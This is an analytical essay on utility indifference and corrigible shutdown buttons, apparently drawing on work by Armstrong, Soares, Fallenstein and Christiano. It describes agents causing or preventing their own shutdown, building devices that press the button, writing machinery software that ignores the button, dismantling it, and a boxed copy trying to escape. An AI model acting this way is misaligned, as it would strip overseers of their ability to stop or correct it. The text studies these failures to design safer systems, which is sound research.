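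Payoffs that two options share can matter too. In Baccelli's example, the manager controls her own employee's promotion but cannot affect the 1/2 chance that somebody else's employee is promoted. The table gives her payoffs in dollars.

| Bet | Both promoted | Only the other employee | Only her employee | Neither | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 50 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| g | 0 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
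| f′ | 50 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| g′ | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 75 |

She prefers f to g but g′ to f′. Within each pair, the payoffs differ only if the other employee is promoted, and they differ in the same way in both pairs. In Savage's theory, the payoffs that are the same within each pair would cancel out. Here they affect whether she should promote her own employee, just as the flat fee affects whether the firm should tamper with the coin.

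### What influence reveals about beliefs

If the firm can tamper with the coin, an observer can infer both the probability of heads and the value of C from its choices, which was impossible when the firm could not affect the coin. First, the observer varies the profit on heads until the firm no longer cares whether heads becomes more likely. That profit equals C, which is 5 under the original contract. Next, the observer finds the profit on heads at which the firm would be indifferent between guaranteed heads and an untouched coin with a profit of 10 on heads. If that profit is 7.5, the untouched coin's probability of heads p satisfies p × (10 − 5) = 7.5 − 5, so p = 1/2.

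This calculation assumes that the firm values each unit of profit on heads equally and believes it can guarantee heads. If it could only make heads more likely, its choices would reveal the ratios of the probabilities but not the probabilities themselves, because halving them all would leave every comparison unchanged.

Karni developed a general theory in which the observer sees both people's bets and the actions by which they influence events. A person might change her diet to reduce her risk of a heart attack and also buy health insurance, which is a bet on her health. Karni looks for "constant utility bets", whose payoffs exactly offset the direct effect of good or bad health on her utility. These bets leave a recognisable pattern in her choices, so Karni can derive unique probabilities of events given each action without Savage's assumption that a consequence is equally good in every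 state.

Drèze thought that influence would solve the problem even if the observer could not see the actions, as long as the person could influence every state. Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states, in which the person can change every state's probability but the first and third states are always equally likely. Her choices would be the same if the third state were always three times as likely as the first, her utility in the first state were twice as great, and her utility in the third were two-thirds as great. The observer also can't use bets to distinguish a person with this kind of influence from an extreme optimist who judges every bet by the most favourable probabilities she considers possible.

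Baccelli's other objection is that these probabilities depend on what the person plans to do. In the firm's case, the observer learned the chance of heads if the firm left the coin alone. An observer who could not see the firm's actions would have no general way to separate the firm's beliefs about the coin from its beliefs about its own power over the coin. Anyone who wanted to use the firm's beliefs to make their own decisions would need to separate the two.

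### Causing heads and having evidence of heads

P(X | a) can be high because a causes X or because a is a sign of X. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should use this conditional probability in both cases. Under causal decision theory, it should use the probability that X would occur if it did a, which leaves out any connection that does not run from the action to the event. The two theories give the same result for tampering, which causes heads, but can differ when the firm's action is evidence about a coin that the firm cannot affect.

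Suppose that somebody predicted the firm's action yesterday, placed the coin heads up if the prediction was B and tails up if it was A, and sealed the box. Whichever action the firm takes, it thinks the prediction was right with probability 0.9. So the probability of heads is 0.1 given A and 0.9 given B. With profits of 10 and 8 and a fee of 5, evidential decision theory gives

- for A, 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5
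- for B, 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7

and so recommends B. Causal decision theory recommends A. The coin is already in the box, and if heads has probability p, A is better by 2p. With a fee of 12, the evidential values are 11.8 for A and 8.4 for B, so both theories recommend A. The fee therefore changes the evidential firm's choice but not the causal firm's, although neither can touch the coin.

If designers want an evidential agent to ignore the probability of an event, its actions must neither affect the event nor give the agent evidence about it. These requirements are equivalent in Armstrong and O'Rourke's models, because the agent's choice of policy carries no information about the initial state of the world. That assumption would fail if somebody had set up the initial state based on a prediction of the agent's policy.

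Making utility depend on a random event can change which decision theory an agent appears to follow. Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, proposed choosing a random event that an AI cannot manipulate and making whatever matters depend on it. Nate Soares replied that this could produce the behaviour recommended by causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent may take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. But suppose the agent's utility varies only in rare worlds where a random event has made the prediction unreliable. If its choice is no longer evidence about the closed box in those worlds,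 it should take both boxes. Armstrong answered that he had meant the method for external events that could have turned out differently, not for the agent's own decisions.

### Can a random event put influence out of reach?

Designers could try to remove the incentive to tamper by using an event that nobody can affect. In his 2010 proposal, Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss, partly because the outcome's probability would stay constant until the measurement. His 2015 suggestions included a chaotic process and the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process.

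A good choice of event can prevent the agent from changing the odds of a particular measurement, but the utility function must also specify what counts as the result. If X is the event that a detector displays a 1, the agent can interfere with the detector. If X is the event that some measurement gives a 1, the agent can keep measuring. If each measurement has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a 1, a million independent measurements have about a 63% chance of giving at least one. Specifying a single measurement at a fixed time would rule out repetition, but the agent might still prevent the measurement. Armstrong's 2010 method leaves utility unchanged in worlds where the event does not take place at all, and he warned that a self-improving AI might undermine the method by making defection more valuable in those worlds.

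The chess example also applies to a perfectly random coin, because the agent changes only how its reward depends on the result. The agent can also still move good outcomes into the worlds that count. Suppose the firm and a partner each earn a profit of 10, and the contract guarantees the firm exactly 5 if a fair quantum coin, which nobody can influence, lands tails. They agree that the firm will take both profits on heads and the partner will take both on tails. The partner still expects 10, but the firm now expects ½ × 20 + ½ × 5 = 12.5 instead of 7.5.

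When the worlds that count are very improbable, even a tiny credence in a strange way of bringing them about can affect the agent's choices. Suppose the true chance of heads is one in a million, but the firm assigns a probability of one in a billion to the hypothesis that an elaborate ritual would guarantee heads. Performing the ritual then raises its estimate of the chance by about 0.1%, and with a fee of 5 the firm would accept a fall in profit from 10 to just over 9.995 to perform it. If the designers made heads rarer still, at one in a trillion, the ritual would multiply the firm's estimate by about 1,000, and the firm would perform it for any profit above about 5.005. In reply to Armstrong's 2015 proposal, Paul Christiano similarly warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. This problem limits how improbable designers can safely make the worlds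 that count.

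## Compensating the agent so that influence is worth nothing

A firm with a fixed fee gains from tampering with the coin because the fee differs from what it could earn on heads. Whoever writes the contract could remove this incentive by letting the fee vary, without protecting the coin. Suppose that on tails the firm receives whatever it could have expected to earn on heads, given the action it took. However the coin lands, the firm then expects 10 if it leaves the coin alone and 9 if it spends 1 on tampering, so it doesn't tamper.

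In the formula for expected utility, C + P(X | a)(V(a) − C), this means replacing the constant C with V(a). The second part is then zero, and the expected utility of an action is V(a), whatever the probability of X. A compensating term is an amount that designers add to utility in one class of worlds so that its expected utility equals that of another class. Utility indifference is the method of using such terms so that an agent gains nothing by changing the probability of an event. Utility is no longer constant on tails, because the payment there depends on the firm's action. But the payment depends only on what the action would have earned on heads, so the firm can still ignore the tails-worlds when it chooses.

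### Armstrong's construction

In Armstrong's 2010 proposal, a random event gives either 1 or 0, and a 1 sets off explosives that could destroy the AI. The designers make a 1 very likely.

The construction starts by grouping worlds. Two worlds belong to the same group if they have the same history up to the random event, including everything the AI has done. Each group E then splits into E1, the worlds where the result is 1, and E0, the worlds where it is 0. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utilities of these two parts. The new utility function leaves the old one, u, unchanged in E0 and in worlds where the event never takes place. In each world w of E1, it equals

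u(w) − U(E1) + U(E0).

Suppose the AI can either leave the explosives alone or disarm them first, which takes some effort.

| History before the event | U(E1) | U(E0) | Compensating term in E1 | New average in E1 and E0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the explosives alone | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Disarms them first | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If a result of 1 has a probability of 99%, the original utility function gives an expected utility of 0.1 for leaving the explosives alone and 9 for disarming them. After compensation, the values are 10 and 9, so the AI leaves the explosives alone.

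Armstrong first proves that the two parts of every group, E1 and E0, have the same average under the new function. The function adds U(E0) − U(E1) to the utility of every world in E1, which changes the average there from U(E1) to U(E0). He then proves that, until the event takes place, the agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of a 1. The worlds within a group are indistinguishable until the event, so any evidence the agent gets before then rules out a whole group or none of it, and the averages of E1 and E0 stay equal.

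The balance also holds for classes that combine several groups, as long as a 1 is equally likely in each group. So the AI can start with coarse groups and refine them as it learns to tell histories apart. If the designers have a rougher version of the utility function that they can understand, they can use it to check that the averages match.

### A compensated shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied the idea to a system with a shutdown button. They wanted the system to shut down when somebody presses the button, but to have no incentive to cause or prevent a press. It should build successors only if they also obey the button. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal goal.

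In their model, the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button and perhaps other news, and acts again. Let u be its normal utility function and d a utility function that rewards a safe shutdown. If the agent simply used u when nobody pressed the button and d when somebody did, it would try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which offered more utility. Rescaling d in advance would not be enough, because if the agent later won a lottery, it could achieve more by continuing to run and so would have a reason to prevent its shutdown. The compensation therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

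Let s be 1 if somebody presses the button and 0 if nobody does. If a is the agent's first action, the compensated utility U is

- u, if s = 0
- d − E[d | s = 1; a] + E[u | s = 0; a], if s = 1.

The "; a" means that the probabilities are those that hold if the agent takes action a. For example, if an action has an expected u of 10 without a press and an expected d of 2 after a press, the compensating term is −2 + 10 = 8. The term doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent does what is best according to d, which is to shut down.

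Before the press, the agent has to compare its possible first actions. If nobody presses the button, the expected value of U is E[u | s = 0; a]. If somebody does, it is

E[d | s = 1; a] − E[d | s = 1; a] + E[u | s = 0; a] = E[u | s = 0; a].

Both cases have the same expected value, so their probabilities make no difference to the total:

E[U; a] = E[u | s = 0; a].

This is the conditional value V(a), with X as the event that nobody presses the button. The agent would not accept any loss of u to change the probability of a press. It chooses its first action exactly as an agent with utility u would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. With compensation, this equivalence holds even if the agent can influence whether the button is pressed, while with a fixed constant it holds only if the agent can't.

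Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar term for the robot at the concert venue, whose goal changes from avoiding penalties at the door to earning rewards at the bar. The term cancels the robot's expected earnings at the bar, so it gains nothing from handing out extra wristbands. Instead, it judges age by looks, because that minimizes its expected penalty at the door. Later it serves everyone with a wristband, including some teenagers who looked old enough. The method works well here partly because the goal changes at a fixed time in every world, so the robot can't choose which worlds contain the change.

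### The infinite improbability drive

An agent with a shutdown button may be able to choose which worlds contain a press. Compensation makes the total probability of a press irrelevant to the agent, but the agent can still raise E[u | s = 0; a], the average of u over worlds without a press, by causing a press in worlds where u would otherwise be low.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The coin then lands heads in every world where the button isn't pressed, so the expected utility of building the arm is 10. The agent builds it, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

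The same reasoning applies to outcomes much less likely than heads. In an example from Fallenstein, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose keeping its money is worth 10 to the agent, the ticket costs 1, and the ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a prize worth 1,000. Without the device, buying a ticket has an expected utility of 9.001, so the agent keeps its money. With the device, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so buying one has an expected utility of 1,009. The agent buys the ticket, which almost certainly loses, and the device shuts the agent down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another author of *Corrigibility*, called this an "infinite improbability drive", because the agent acts as if it could make arbitrarily unlikely things happen.

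A fixed constant also rewards sorting, but less. With a fee of 5, a firm that chose heads only when its profit was 20 would expect 12.5. If the fee instead matched its expected profit on heads, sorting would raise the fee to 20 as well, and the firm would expect ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20. With the fixed fee, every bad world that the firm moves to tails still brings in only 5. Compensation makes those worlds as valuable as the good ones, so the firm gains by moving all but the very best. In the lottery example, a fixed utility of 5 after a press would make the ticket and the device worth only about 5.001, and the agent would not buy them.

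Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its own shutdown button might commit to destructive actions whenever it was disappointed, so that people would shut it down. If it expected people to press the button after news it considered very good, it would have an incentive to change how they reacted.

An article on the website Arbital explains that giving u and d fixed weights instead, such as 75% and 25%, regardless of the true probability of a press, has the same flaw. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if the asteroid hits and not pressing it otherwise. It then acts as if the chance of an impact were only 25%.

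Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help. The agent would ask what would happen if something prevented a press, without treating the lack of a press as evidence about the coin. The probability of heads would then stay at 1/2 even if the agent built the arm, so the agent would gain nothing by building it. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule, but according to the Arbital article, an agent following it might misbehave because it would assign very low or zero probability to the actual world.

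### Tying the compensation to a rare event

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a button that sends a shutdown signal along a wire. A random event on the wire lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers compensate the agent in the worlds where the signal gets through, using the worlds where it is blocked as the reference. They only have to define this event for the AI, which is easier than defining what counts as somebody pressing the button. They also avoid giving a powerful system false beliefs, which might have unpredictable effects.

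Fallenstein wrote out a version of this method in the same notation as before. Let x be 1 if the random event lets signals through and 0 if it blocks them. The agent's utility is u unless s and x are both 1, in which case it is

d − E[d | s = 1, x = 1; a] + E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a].

The expected value of d cancels again, which leaves

E[U; a] = P(s = 0; a) E[u | s = 0; a] + P(s = 1; a) E[u | s = 1, x = 0; a].

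The agent can no longer avoid the loss from a losing ticket by pressing the button. If the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent values the result as if the event had blocked the signal and left the agent running with a losing ticket, which is worth 9. The ticket and the device together are therefore worth 0.000001 × 1,009 + 0.999999 × 9 = 9.001, and the agent prefers to keep its money.

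This repair assumes that the agent cannot affect the random event and that the event is independent of everything else. The worlds where the event blocks the signal are then a fair sample of all the worlds where the button is pressed, so tickets win no more often in them. If the agent could control the event, it could press the button in every world and arrange for the signal to fail only if the ticket won. The reference worlds would then all contain a winning ticket, and buying it would again seem worth 1,009. Fallenstein could not find a way to build such a device when the assumption holds, but was not sure whether its impossibility could be proved.

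### A ruinous bet

The agent's true beliefs about the random event may differ greatly from the weights it uses when it acts. It knows that the signal will almost certainly get through, but after a button press it chooses as if the signal could not. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's method therefore leads to bad gambles, and Fallenstein gives an example.

Suppose the chance of the event blocking the signal is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The agent owns assets worth 10 and meets a businessperson who owns assets worth 100. The agent offers to press its own shutdown button and make a bet. It will hand over everything it owns if the signal gets through, and the businessperson will do the same if the event blocks the signal. The businessperson sees an almost certain gain of 10. The agent evaluates the bet using only the worlds where the event blocks the signal, so it values refusing at 10 and accepting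 at 10 + 100 = 110. It therefore makes the bet and almost certainly loses everything.

A defender of the method can reply that the bet is bad only by a standard the agent doesn't share. Losing its assets lowers u, but u doesn't count in the worlds where the signal gets through. The agent understands the odds, and the bet raises its expected utility from 10 to 110. The firm whose guarantor covered its losses on tails accepted a similar bet for the same reason. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the results of the 2015 paper follow straightforwardly from maximising expected utility and don't depend on unusual ideas about agents.

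The reply shows that the agent is not irrational, but that doesn't help its designers much. They will almost certainly find themselves in a world where the signal gets through, and they may have wanted to keep the assets. Even without a gambler, the agent could borrow money that it must repay only if the signal gets through, and it would accept any rate of interest.

The agent may also later adopt the standard that it ignored. In Armstrong's 2015 proposal, the signal can replace u with any new goal, such as a corrected version of the old one. Suppose an agent makes bricks and knows its designers will soon switch it to growing timber. It would burn down a forest to make one more brick, and would regret this after the switch. Armstrong also proves that if the agent could make more bricks by waiting until after the switch, it would wait, even though it knows it will no longer want to make them.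 He considers it a feature of the method that the agent sacrifices its future values, since indifference requires this, but concedes that it may be undesirable.

A cleverer compensating term may not solve the problem. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* considers two conditions on an agent's preferences. One is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown, which robust indifference seems to require. The other is that the agent chooses sanely between actions that give the event the same probability. Accepting and refusing the bet are two such actions once the agent has pressed the button. No agent can robustly and coherently satisfy both conditions, so designers who want indifference may have to keep the agent away from certain bets by other means.

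### Would the agent keep the arrangement?

An AI system that can write software or modify itself could remove its own shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button would take a little extra time. The table gives illustrative values for the 2015 construction.

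| Software for the machinery | Expected u without a press | Expected d after a press | Compensating term | Expected U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −98 | 108 | 10 |

If the agent writes software that ignores the button, a shutdown would be disastrous, but the compensating term grows by enough to offset the whole loss. The agent therefore writes such software to save time. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain in u and however large the loss in d.

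The Arbital article traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the expected value of d. Because of this sign, anything that makes shutdown worse also raises the compensation. The agent could avoid this by judging future events by the current value of the term. But it would then disapprove of later versions of itself that used a different value, so its preferences would be inconsistent over time.

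According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version avoids this failure. That seems doubtful for the form Fallenstein wrote down, because d cancels out of that formula too and the agent has no stake in a safe shutdown until the signal arrives. Armstrong acknowledges that his agent might not preserve the mechanism for changing its values and could create subagents without it, although he thinks a small change to the method might help. He also notes that an indifferent agent might dismantle the button if it needed raw materials, so designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

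Armstrong had been more hopeful in 2010. Applying the compensation procedure to a function that already includes it changes nothing, and he expected an AI with such a function to replace it only with another of the same kind, unless it had some special reason to change, such as another agent threatening to blow up every AI with a compensated utility function. He warned that designers could not take this stability for granted even without such a threat.

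The compensating term may also be unstable. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete the term without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under the new goal. If that reward is 10 and the designers subtract 99% of it, the agent keeps a stake of 0.1 in the new goal. But an agent that could influence whether its goal changed would then give up as much as 0.1 in reward to bring the change about. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a more detailed model of agents that can reason about preserving their utility functions, and uses it to prove that a safety layer could counteract the incentive to resist changes to their goals.

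### When the reference worlds become impossible

To calculate a compensating term, the agent needs the average utility of worlds that might not happen. In the 2015 construction, this average is E[u | s = 0; a], taken over worlds where nobody presses the button. If some action makes a press certain, these worlds have zero probability, and calculating the average requires dividing zero by zero.

The same thing can happen with Armstrong's random event. If the designers use an ordinary coin toss, an AI might work out from the coin's motion that it will land heads. The tails-worlds then have zero probability before the coin lands, and the AI has nothing to use as a reference. Armstrong warned that the resulting errors would depend on how the designers had programmed the AI, which was another reason to prefer a quantum measurement. For a similar reason, he advised against setting the probability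 of blocking the shutdown signal to zero, because this might interfere with the AI's calculations about what would happen if the event did block it.

He also describes a method that needs no averages. Suppose each world is specified by the values of many underlying physical variables, one of which records whether the signal gets through. Every world where it gets through has a twin where the event blocks it and all the other variables are the same. The designers can give each world the utility of its twin. This involves no division, so it works even when the twins have zero probability, but the AI needs a model that identifies the twin of every world, including twins that it knows cannot be actual.

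## Strong evidence that the worlds that count are not actual

Suppose somebody shows the firm with the flat fee a photograph of its coin lying tails up. Heads is now very unlikely, but the firm should still take action A and try just as hard to earn a profit on heads. The evidence e lowers the probability of heads to P(X | e), but as long as this probability is above zero and the firm can't affect the coin, its size doesn't change the ranking of actions. The ranking depends only on E[u | X, e, a], which is the conditional value V(a) recalculated given the evidence.

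Evidence can still change what the firm does, because it rules out some heads-worlds and leaves others. For a world w in X, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | X, e) = P(w | X) P(e | w) / P(e | X).

Every probability on the right-hand side concerns worlds in X. So it matters how well each heads-world explains the photograph, but not how well the tails-worlds do. The photograph rules out heads-worlds where it would be genuine, leaving only those where it is forged. If the forger has no connection with the firm's business, A is still worth 10 and B is still worth 8. But if the most likely forger is the firm's biggest customer, the firm should plan for a dishonest customer, even though it believes the photograph is genuine.

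### A witness who reports tails

Suppose a witness has looked at the coin, which is fair. The witness is truthful with probability 0.99 and otherwise answers every question at random. The witness says that the coin landed tails.

| Coin | Witness | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Truthful | 0.495 | 0 |
| Heads | Answers at random | 0.005 | 0.005 |
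| Tails | Truthful | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| Tails | Answers at random | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The probability of heads has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005. The witness is still 99% likely to be truthful, but in every remaining heads-world the witness answers at random, since a truthful witness would have said heads.

Now the same witness forecasts rain, and the firm has to stock either umbrellas or sun hats. On heads, the right stock for the weather earns a profit of 10 and the wrong stock earns nothing. On tails, the firm receives 5 as before. If the chance of rain was 20% before the forecast, the firm should now think rain is about 98% likely, but it stocks sun hats. The forecast is random in the remaining heads-worlds, so the chance of rain there is still 20%, and the expected profit there is 8 from sun hats and 2 from umbrellas. A firm whose profit did not depend on the coin would stock umbrellas and expect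 to earn about 9.8.

The firm with the flat fee ignores the forecast because the forecast is worthless in the only worlds where the firm's stock matters, not because the firm believes the witness is unreliable. Its effective disbelief in tails therefore affects how it treats reports on other subjects, since it acts as if any source that reported tails were faulty.

The robot at the concert venue behaves similarly. In one version that Armstrong and O'Rourke analyse, the robot gains 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a minor, but only if a human has checked the customer. Drinks for unchecked customers don't affect its reward. Suppose the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks old enough and receives no penalty. The customer is then an adult with probability 200/299, or about 67%, hardly more than before. The probability of a check has fallen from 1% to 2/299, or about 0.67%,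 because some checks would have led to a penalty. But in every remaining world with a check, the customer is an adult, so the robot serves the drink as if it were sure of the customer's age. It would do so even if serving a checked minor cost it 1,000, although about a third of the customers it serves this way are minors.

### A signal that random noise might overwrite

Armstrong used this effect of evidence to design an AI that acts as if an event were almost certain when its designers know it is almost impossible. The AI may be much smarter than the designers and know everything they know. In this design, a signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. It nearly always arrives intact, but very rarely the random motion of the molecules replaces it with a random signal. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle, because many molecules would have to move together by coincidence. He assumes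 that the AI can neither cause a miracle nor make one more likely. The AI's utility is the same in every world without a miracle, so X is the event that a miracle happens.

The wire leads to a second AI, the receiver, which switches on if it gets one particular 100-digit binary code, "ON", and erases itself if it gets any other. The designers send ON. A miracle has a tiny probability, ε. It is equally likely to produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰ codes, so it produces ON with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

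| What happens to the signal | Probability | Receiver | AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives intact | 1 − ε | Switches on | Constant |
| The gas overwrites ON with another code | ε(1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰) | Erases itself | Varies |
| The gas overwrites ON with ON | ε2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Switches on | Varies |

In almost all of the worlds that count, the receiver erases itself before the signal arrives. The AI therefore prepares for a future without the receiver, although it expects the receiver to switch on. Suppose that preparing to work alone is worth 10 without the receiver and 0 with it, and that preparing to cooperate is worth the reverse. The conditional value is then almost exactly 10 for preparing to work alone and about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ for preparing to cooperate.

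Then ON arrives, as the AI expected. Only the worlds where the gas overwrote ON with ON still count. The receiver is on in all of them, so the AI abandons its preparations and starts to cooperate. It acts as if a miracle had reproduced the signal, even though everyone, including the AI, knows that the original signal almost certainly went through. Armstrong therefore calls this a false thermodynamic miracle.

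The design depends on the difference between P(W) and P(W | X), where W is the set of worlds in which ON arrives. P(W) = 1 − ε + ε2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is close to 1, whereas P(W | X) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The designers can be nearly sure that ON will arrive, but until it does, the AI acts as if its arrival were almost impossible. Armstrong notes that designers could make an AI act as if it believed almost anything, without giving it false beliefs, by changing what is at the far end of the wire.

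They would have to specify where and when the miracle takes place. If a disturbance after the last digit had passed also counted as the miracle, ON would arrive intact in many of the worlds that count, and the AI might prepare to cooperate from the start.

The AI makes its preparations even though it knows it will almost certainly abandon them, because nearly all the worlds where it abandons them are constant worlds, in which wasted work does not lower its utility. Postponing the preparations until the signal arrived would help only in the worlds where the gas overwrote ON with ON, so the AI would give up at most about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of its conditional value for the chance to wait. Its designers, who will almost certainly bear the loss from the wasted work, might give up much more.

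Armstrong also described a version without gas. A predictor runs the AI to find the probability it assigns to each 100-digit code, then sends the code with the lowest probability. If several codes tie, it sends the first of these in order. Raising a code's probability makes the predictor less likely to send it, so the AI's only consistent choice seems to be to give every code a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. All the codes then tie, and the designers know that the predictor will send a hundred zeros. Armstrong thought the physical version was more secure, because an AI might evade the computational restrictions or fail to make its probabilities exactly equal.

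### Would the AI stop, or try to escape?

Armstrong wrote that the AI would "backtrack" once ON had arrived. One reader took this to mean that the AI would see that no miracle had happened, conclude that its actions no longer mattered, and go into standby. On that reading, the designers would need a separate rule to make it return to its earlier behaviour. Another participant replied that a miracle might have turned ON into ON, in which case the AI's actions still matter and it has a reason to carry on. The reader came to agree. The size of C makes no difference here either, although the reader had at first assumed that it must be low.

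The AI would stop only if it were certain that the gas had not overwritten the signal. A sensor on the wire would not normally be enough. If the sensor registered no disturbance, the worlds that still counted would be those where the gas overwrote ON with ON and the sensor missed it. The AI would then act as if the sensor were faulty, just as the firm ignored the witness's forecast. This qualifies the claim, from the same discussion, that after ON arrives the AI behaves exactly like an AI that cares about all worlds, because an AI that cared about all worlds would still trust the sensor.

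Another dispute concerned using this method for tests. Designers could copy an AI, make the copy's utility constant in worlds without a miracle, and observe the copy to learn what the original would do if it believed in the miracle. A critic thought this very dangerous, because the copy would sacrifice anything in the worlds without a miracle for a gain in the worlds with one. If the designers kept it in a "box", cut off from the outside world, it would presumably try to get out. A defender answered that a copy that can't affect the miracle or modify its own utility function does exactly what the original would do if it believed in the miracle. The critic replied that this requires a perfect simulation of the environment. If the copy noticed an imperfection, it might realise it was in a simulation and try to undermine the original or the people running the test. The defender responded that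 the original would pose the same problem in the same simulation.

They were making different comparisons. The copy is no more reckless than an AI convinced of the miracle. But it can be far more reckless than the original with its true beliefs, because the original may care about damage in worlds without a miracle and the copy does not. Constant utility gives the copy no new reason to leave the box, but it removes any reason to avoid the damage an escape would do in those worlds. A designer would therefore need a box that works without the copy's cooperation.

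### Far-fetched explanations

Christiano raised two objections in his reply to Armstrong's 2015 proposal, one of which was that conditioning on extremely improbable events leads to strange beliefs. These include sceptical hypotheses, such as that the agent lives in a simulation or that somebody has forged everything it sees.

The example of the firm's witness can show how these hypotheses come to dominate. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that somebody has bribed every witness to say tails, however the coin landed. Without a bribe, each witness independently tells the truth with probability 0.99 and otherwise answers at random.

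| Witnesses, all of whom say tails | Probability of heads | Share of remaining heads-worlds with bribery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.013% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.010% | 99.9% |

One mistaken witness is much more likely than a plot, but three independent mistakes are far less likely than a plot. With three witnesses, the firm therefore acts as if there were a conspiracy, although it still puts the chance of one at only about one in five thousand. More witnesses would hardly lower the probability of heads further, because bribed witnesses would all say tails.

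The AI at the end of the wire faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in 10²⁰ to an odd physical theory on which the gas always overwrites signals with exact copies of themselves. If this counts as a miracle, then once ON has arrived, the theory is more than ten billion times as probable as the coincidence Armstrong had in mind, so the AI would plan for a world where the theory is true.

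Designers could try to exclude sceptical hypotheses by making the AI extremely confident in its model of the world, but Christiano expected this to have strange effects of its own.

### What people do when the button fails

Christiano's other objection, which he considered more serious, was that the agent's behaviour becomes very sensitive to what people would do in extremely improbable cases. Suppose a button sets off explosives with a probability of 99.9999%, and the AI makes its decisions as if the explosives will never go off. In the worlds that count, people press the button and nothing happens. Christiano pointed out that they would probably panic and turn the AI off anyway.

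Suppose the AI can do a careful job worth 10, which takes a week, or a hasty job worth 4, which it can finish today. It expects people to press the button tonight with probability 0.8. If they did nothing after the button failed, the AI would do the careful job. But if they would pull the plug, the careful job is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the AI does the hasty one. The designers wanted the AI to ignore the explosives, but it chooses the hasty job because people would pull the plug after a failure that almost certainly won't happen.

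Armstrong similarly warned that, in the wire example, the AI would think very carefully about how people would react to a real miracle. Before the signal arrives, the AI should plan for engineers who want to know why the receiver erased itself. After ON arrives, this problem largely disappears, because a miracle that turns ON into ON looks like an ordinary transmission.

### Using events that happen fairly often

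Designers can reduce both problems by choosing an event that is only moderately improbable. Christiano called it natural to condition on reasonably likely counterfactuals, and thought his objections might not matter for some purposes. Suppose a far-fetched hypothesis has a probability of one in a million and implies X. If X also has a 1% chance of happening for ordinary reasons, the hypothesis accounts for only about 0.01% of the worlds that count. If the ordinary chance is one in a billion, it accounts for 99.9% of them. People also have more experience of events that happen one time in a hundred, so their reactions are easier to predict and less likely to involve panic.

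*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes an arrangement of this kind for machine learning. Developers often train a system on examples labelled with the right answers and then deploy it. The system may fail because conditions have changed, or because it has learned patterns that held only in the training examples. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random sample of the cases that the system handles after deployment, choosing each case only after the system has made its decision, and the system continues to learn from them. If the system can't predict which cases people will choose, the labelled cases do not differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well on the labelled cases should also behave well on the rest. The article describes strict randomness as excessive for most purposes but useful for thinking about very powerful systems.

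The timing matters because evidence can turn a moderately probable event into a very improbable one. Suppose the robot at the concert venue learned from a reliable source that the human inspector had gone home. A check would then happen only in worlds where the source was wrong or a second inspector was hiding nearby, and the robot would plan for those worlds. Waiting until the robot has acted to choose which customers to check prevents it from getting such evidence in time.

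A moderately probable event will also sometimes happen. A human can easily check one customer in a hundred, but a shutdown button that fails one time in a hundred may be too dangerous to use. The button's designers have to accept either that it fails more often or that the worlds that count are stranger.

### Zero, and numbers close to zero

If P(X | e) is exactly zero, no worlds that count remain, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action unless it keeps using its earlier probabilities. The robot at the concert venue never reaches this point, because nothing it can observe proves that nobody checked.

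Whether evidence can reduce a probability to zero depends on what the agent treats as certain. If the firm treats "the camera showed tails" as certain, worlds where the coin landed heads and the camera was faulty remain possible. Treating "the coin landed tails" as certain rules out every heads-world. So designers who want an agent to keep its aim should make it treat its sensor readings as certain, but not the conclusions it draws from them.

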